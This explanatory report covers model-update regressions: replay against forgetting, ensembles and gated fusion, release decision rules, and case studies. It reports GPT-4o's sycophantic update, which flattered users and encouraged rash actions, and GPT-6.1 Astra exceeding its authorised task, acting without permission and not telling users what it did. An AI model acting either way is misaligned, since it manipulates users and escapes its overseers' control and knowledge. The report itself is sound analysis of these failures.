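*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the second term. One trains the model to predict the next token of the old text, as in ordinary training. The other penalises the KL divergence between the baseline's predictions on that text and the current model's, so it discourages any change in those predictions, even where the baseline was wrong.

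Developers rarely have a model's original training data, so Marek and colleagues had the original model generate a substitute. They gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker for the start of a text, and it produced passages that resembled its training data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

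Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of knowledge and science. The KL version of replay prevented nearly all of this loss and worked equally well with the model's own text and with another model's training data. Next-token training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

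Replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two small models, each with six million parameters, on English and Spanish. They gave one 20 tokens per parameter and the other 17,000. With replay, the lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models had more room. Replay also allowed faster training, because the model could take large steps without forgetting much.

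Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. The Llama test is more realistic, but it measured knowledge and science after replaying text that resembled web pages and documents, so it's unclear whether such text would preserve refusals or a conversational style. AlphaEdit's projection has a similar limit, since it protects only what its sample of text covers. Training on the model's own current answers, as in reinforcement learning, also reduces forgetting and requires no old data, but the developer needs a way to score the answers.

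### Running several models

Separately trained models often make different mistakes, so combining their outputs cancels some of the random differences that cause broken answers. Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new image classifiers with groups of 16 models each. Broken answers fell from 6.44% to 1.70%, and the error rate fell by about four points, but each image then had to go through 16 models. A developer with a single old model can't get quite this result, because the old classifier in this comparison was also a group.

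When a single old model is replaced by a vote of several new ones, adding more new models helps only a little. In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) replaced a small BERT classifier of film reviews with a larger one, which broke 2.18% of answers. A majority vote of five large models lowered this to 2.00%, and a vote of 20 to 1.79%.

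Averaging the old model with one new model worked better and left 1.06% broken. Their own method, gated fusion, trains a small network to choose the mix for each item:

combined scores = (1 − g) × old scores ÷ T + g × new scores

The network sets g between 0 and 1, and T is a fixed number that scales the old model's scores. This left 0.78% of answers broken, with almost the same accuracy. Across three tasks and two kinds of update, gated fusion removed 62% of broken answers on average. The gain disappeared when Lai and colleagues dropped the old model at run time, so each request requires running both models. For repeated questions, stored outputs from the old model can replace the second run. In another update, storing outputs for half of the test items lowered the share of broken answers from 1.63% to 1.26%, while having the old model always available lowered it to 0.71%.

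Träuble and colleagues use an explicit rule to decide whether to replace a stored label. They estimate the probability that each label is right from the accuracy of all the classifiers so far, and replace the old one only if:

P(new label is right) ÷ P(old label is right) > cost of a broken answer ÷ value of a fixed one

If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3, so the rule replaces the label when a broken answer is weighted twice as heavily as a fixed one, but not when it is weighted five times as heavily. With a weighting of 10 to 1, the rule broke 2,112 answers over 16 updates and reached a final accuracy of 77.0%, while always taking the newest label broke 24,214 and reached 79.2%.

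These studies all used a fixed list of categories. A language model that writes free text has no such list, so a developer would have to choose between the old and new models' complete answers or average their probabilities token by token. With a separate adapter, the two models can share base weights, which saves memory, but each request still requires running both.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed to build it | Extra cost at run time | Given up on the target |
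|---|---|---|---|
| Selective application | Examples of right and wrong answers | A detector, and sometimes a second run | Errors the detector misses |
| Positive-congruent training | Task data and the old model | None | 0.2 to 0.7 points in the two updates above |
| Weight averaging | Old weights, and a new model trained from them | None | Up to 0.8 points |
| MUSCLE | Task data and both task models | None | From a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7 |
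| Importance penalty on LoRA | A small sample of old tasks | None | About 1 point or less |
| Replay with KL | Old or self-written text, and the baseline | None | Little if the model has room, more if it doesn't |
| Group of new models | Several training runs | One run per model | None; accuracy usually rose |
| Choice between old and new answers | The old model or its stored answers | Up to one extra run | From almost nothing to 2.2 points |

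Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has its old weights and can generate text with it, so weight averaging and replay are both possible without the original training data. Averaging is easier to try first because it needs no further training. For a steering vector, the closest equivalent is to lower its strength, and a detector can also limit where it acts. Keeping the old model in use has the best measured results, although they come from small classifiers. This takes two runs per request, so it suits cases where broken answers are very harmful and there is enough compute.

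## Deciding whether to keep the change

After reducing the damage, a developer still has to decide whether the fixed answers are worth the broken ones. It's best to write the rules for that decision before the test, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a limit that those results pass.

### What to settle before seeing the results

The margin is the largest fall in accuracy that the developer would accept. A margin of two percentage points allows up to 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and the developer can ask whether users would tolerate that. A margin limits only the net change, so the developer also needs the cost ratio λ, the number of fixed answers needed to make up for one broken answer. The developer can estimate λ by comparing how much a broken answer harms the user with how much a fixed one helps. If a fixed answer saves a customer a five-minute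 phone call and a broken one wastes ten minutes, λ is 2.

Subgroups matter because the gains and losses may go to different people. Suppose 40 of the 800 right answers in the running example were in Welsh, and the change broke 20 of them, out of 60 broken answers in total. Welsh speakers would lose half of their right answers while the overall score rose. The developer should name the subgroups in advance and set a limit for each.

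Some answers, such as a warning about an overdose, may be too important to lose. The developer can list these and reject any change that makes the model get one of them wrong. OpenAI does something similar with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. It tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

A list like this works only if the baseline passes its items reliably. If the baseline passes each of 100 items 99% of the time, an unchanged copy has only a 37% chance of passing all of them. The rules should state how many times to rerun a failed item. (If the baseline itself sometimes misses an overdose, that is a problem whether or not the developer changes anything.)

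The rules also need a default for inconclusive tests. Keeping the baseline is usually sensible because users already know it, unless its errors are dangerous.

### How updates affect people who rely on a model

The right value of λ depends partly on what users know about the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues argue that a person and an AI work well together only if the person knows when to accept the AI's advice. They call an update locally compatible with a user if the new model is right on every item where the old model was right and the user trusted it. An update is globally compatible if the new model is right on every item the old model got right, which makes it locally compatible with every user.

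In the game of judging objects, the AI's errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Workers could not judge the objects by sight, so they could earn money only by learning this rule. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the job themselves. When the AI was right 80% of the time, a worker who always accepted its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), while one who knew the rule averaged 3.2 cents per object.

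Halfway through the game, a compatible update narrowed the rule, for example to small blue squares, so the old habit was still safe. After an incompatible update, workers had to relearn the rule, so their teams did worse than teams with no update.

Under these payments, a worker who accepts a newly wrong answer loses 16 cents instead of gaining the usual 4, so the error costs 20 cents. A fixed answer gains the worker at most 4 cents, and only once the worker has learned to accept it. λ is therefore at least 5 just after the update. If the AI's answers are newly wrong for 5% of all objects, a worker who follows the old rule earns 2.2 cents per object instead of 3.2, even though the AI is more accurate.

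Once the worker knows the new rule, a broken answer costs only the missing 4 cents and λ falls to 1. A developer can therefore reduce the harm from broken answers by telling users where the new model is worse. Bansal and colleagues suggest retraining users or showing them the AI's confidence, but warn that frequent retraining is a burden and that confidence scores are often unreliable.

The game is good evidence about people who regularly use a tool whose errors follow a recognisable pattern. It's weaker evidence about chatbot users, because chatbot errors rarely follow a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned rules more easily when the rules had fewer conditions and no randomness. Someone who never learned when to trust the old model has less to relearn, and someone who accepts every answer benefits from any rise in accuracy.

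### Why some breakage has to be acceptable

A rule that no update may ever break a right answer would block most improvements. Suppose that a change has a 0.5% chance of breaking each of 800 right answers, independently. It would have a 98% chance of breaking at least one of them, however many errors it fixed. Even an unchanged model would often fail this test because of noise. Rejecting a good update also leaves users with all the old errors.

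Bansal and colleagues accept that full global compatibility is hard to achieve. The model of hospital deaths mentioned earlier was one of six that they retrained on more data, and the others predicted deaths, reoffending or unpaid loans. The second version predicted better in all six cases, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's right answers. They therefore propose adding a penalty to the training:

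loss = ordinary error + weight × error on examples the old model got right

Raising the penalty's weight made the new model more compatible with the old one. At first this reduced accuracy only slightly, but the loss grew as the new model approached full compatibility. The penalty worked better than training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, because the old model was less accurate. These models were far simpler than a language model, but the result suggests that before accepting breakage, a developer should look for ways to avoid it that sacrifice little accuracy.

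An update to a support assistant that fixes 80 answers about refunds and breaks 25 about discontinued products might be a tolerable trade. With λ = 2, each broken answer counts twice, so the net score is 80 − 50 = +30. The developer could reasonably ship the update if no subgroup exceeds its limit and nothing on the never-break list fails. Telling users about the weaker area and keeping the old version available for a while would also help.

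### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a release decision can go wrong even after many tests. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

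The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked useful when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The usual tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

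OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model because users had liked it. It now says this was the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

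OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The OpenAI case partly fits the pattern of a good overall score hiding a regression. The A/B test's aggregate measures, such as ratings and how much people used the model, looked positive while a particular behaviour got worse. But a table of fixed and broken answers on the existing tests might not have revealed the problem, because the tests didn't cover that behaviour. OpenAI needed new guard items, such as prompts from users who are angry or about to make a rash decision.

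Users' approval was also an unreliable measure of this fault. People often like agreeable answers, so some of the regression may have counted as an improvement. User ratings had been part of the model's training, and similar ratings were then part of the decision to approve it. If the ratings count a broken answer as fixed, giving broken answers more weight won't correct the score.

### Accounts from 2026

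*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a similar failure, although it involved changes to a product and not to a model's weights. The report traces complaints about Anthropic's coding tool to three changes. One was a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing showed no regressions, so Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The report doesn't give the number of items in that test, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop was chance.

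Another of the changes lowered the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. It had given the worse results too little weight.

The third change was meant to make idle sessions resume faster by clearing the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made the tool clear it again on every later turn. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish this from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt, and plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

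In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly explained a regression in GPT-5.2. He said the company had put coding and reasoning first and "screwed up" the model's writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety regressions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, adds that it sometimes went ahead without permission and used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

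This resembles a rule that certain losses can't be offset by gains elsewhere. Stanciuc gives no figures and doesn't report whether OpenAI set the standard in advance. Refusing the release probably did users little harm, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### The verdict on the 1,000-question example

Suppose the developer in the running example decided before the test to set λ at 2 and the margin at two points, and to keep the baseline if the result was unclear. The second column below shows results for the selective version, which applies the change only to 250 answers that a detector flags as likely errors. These results assume that the fix and break rates stay the same among those answers.

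| | Applied to all 1,000 | Applied to the 250 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | 60 |
| Broken | 60 | 7.5 |
| Net change | +20 | +52.5 |
| Weighted change (λ = 2) | −40 | +45 |
| 95% interval for the weighted change | −75 to −5 | +27 to +63 |

For the change applied to everything, the paired test was inconclusive (p = 0.11), so the gain of 20 could be luck. The data do rule out a two-point loss, and a developer who had set only a margin would have shipped the change. Weighted by λ, however, it is a loss of 40. The uncertainty of that figure comes from:

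standard error = √(fixed + λ² × broken − weighted change² ÷ N)

This gives √(80 + 240 − 1.6), or about 18, so the interval is entirely below zero.

Noise could still have caused the loss, because equal numbers of false fixes and false breaks cancel in the net change but not in the weighted one. An unchanged model with 50 of each would score 50 − 100 = −50, worse than the −40 here. The developer therefore has to rerun the baseline before rejecting the change. If the rerun breaks only about five answers and fixes about five, noise accounts for roughly −5 and the change caused most of the loss.

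In that case, the developer should reject the change as a general update and consider the selective version. The selective version's result depends on the assumed rates. In the worst case, it would fix 30 answers and break 60, for a weighted change of −90, so the developer should first count the fixed and broken answers among the flagged cases.

If the count is close to the table's, the developer should test the selective version on new questions, having chosen it after seeing the first results. About 185 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of this size. But the detector would flag only about 18 that the model had already answered correctly, and even if none of those answers broke, the true break rate among them could be as high as 15%. Another 1,000 questions would include about 100 such cases. The developer should keep the selective version if its weighted gain is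 again clearly above zero, no subgroup exceeds its limit and nothing on the never-break list fails.
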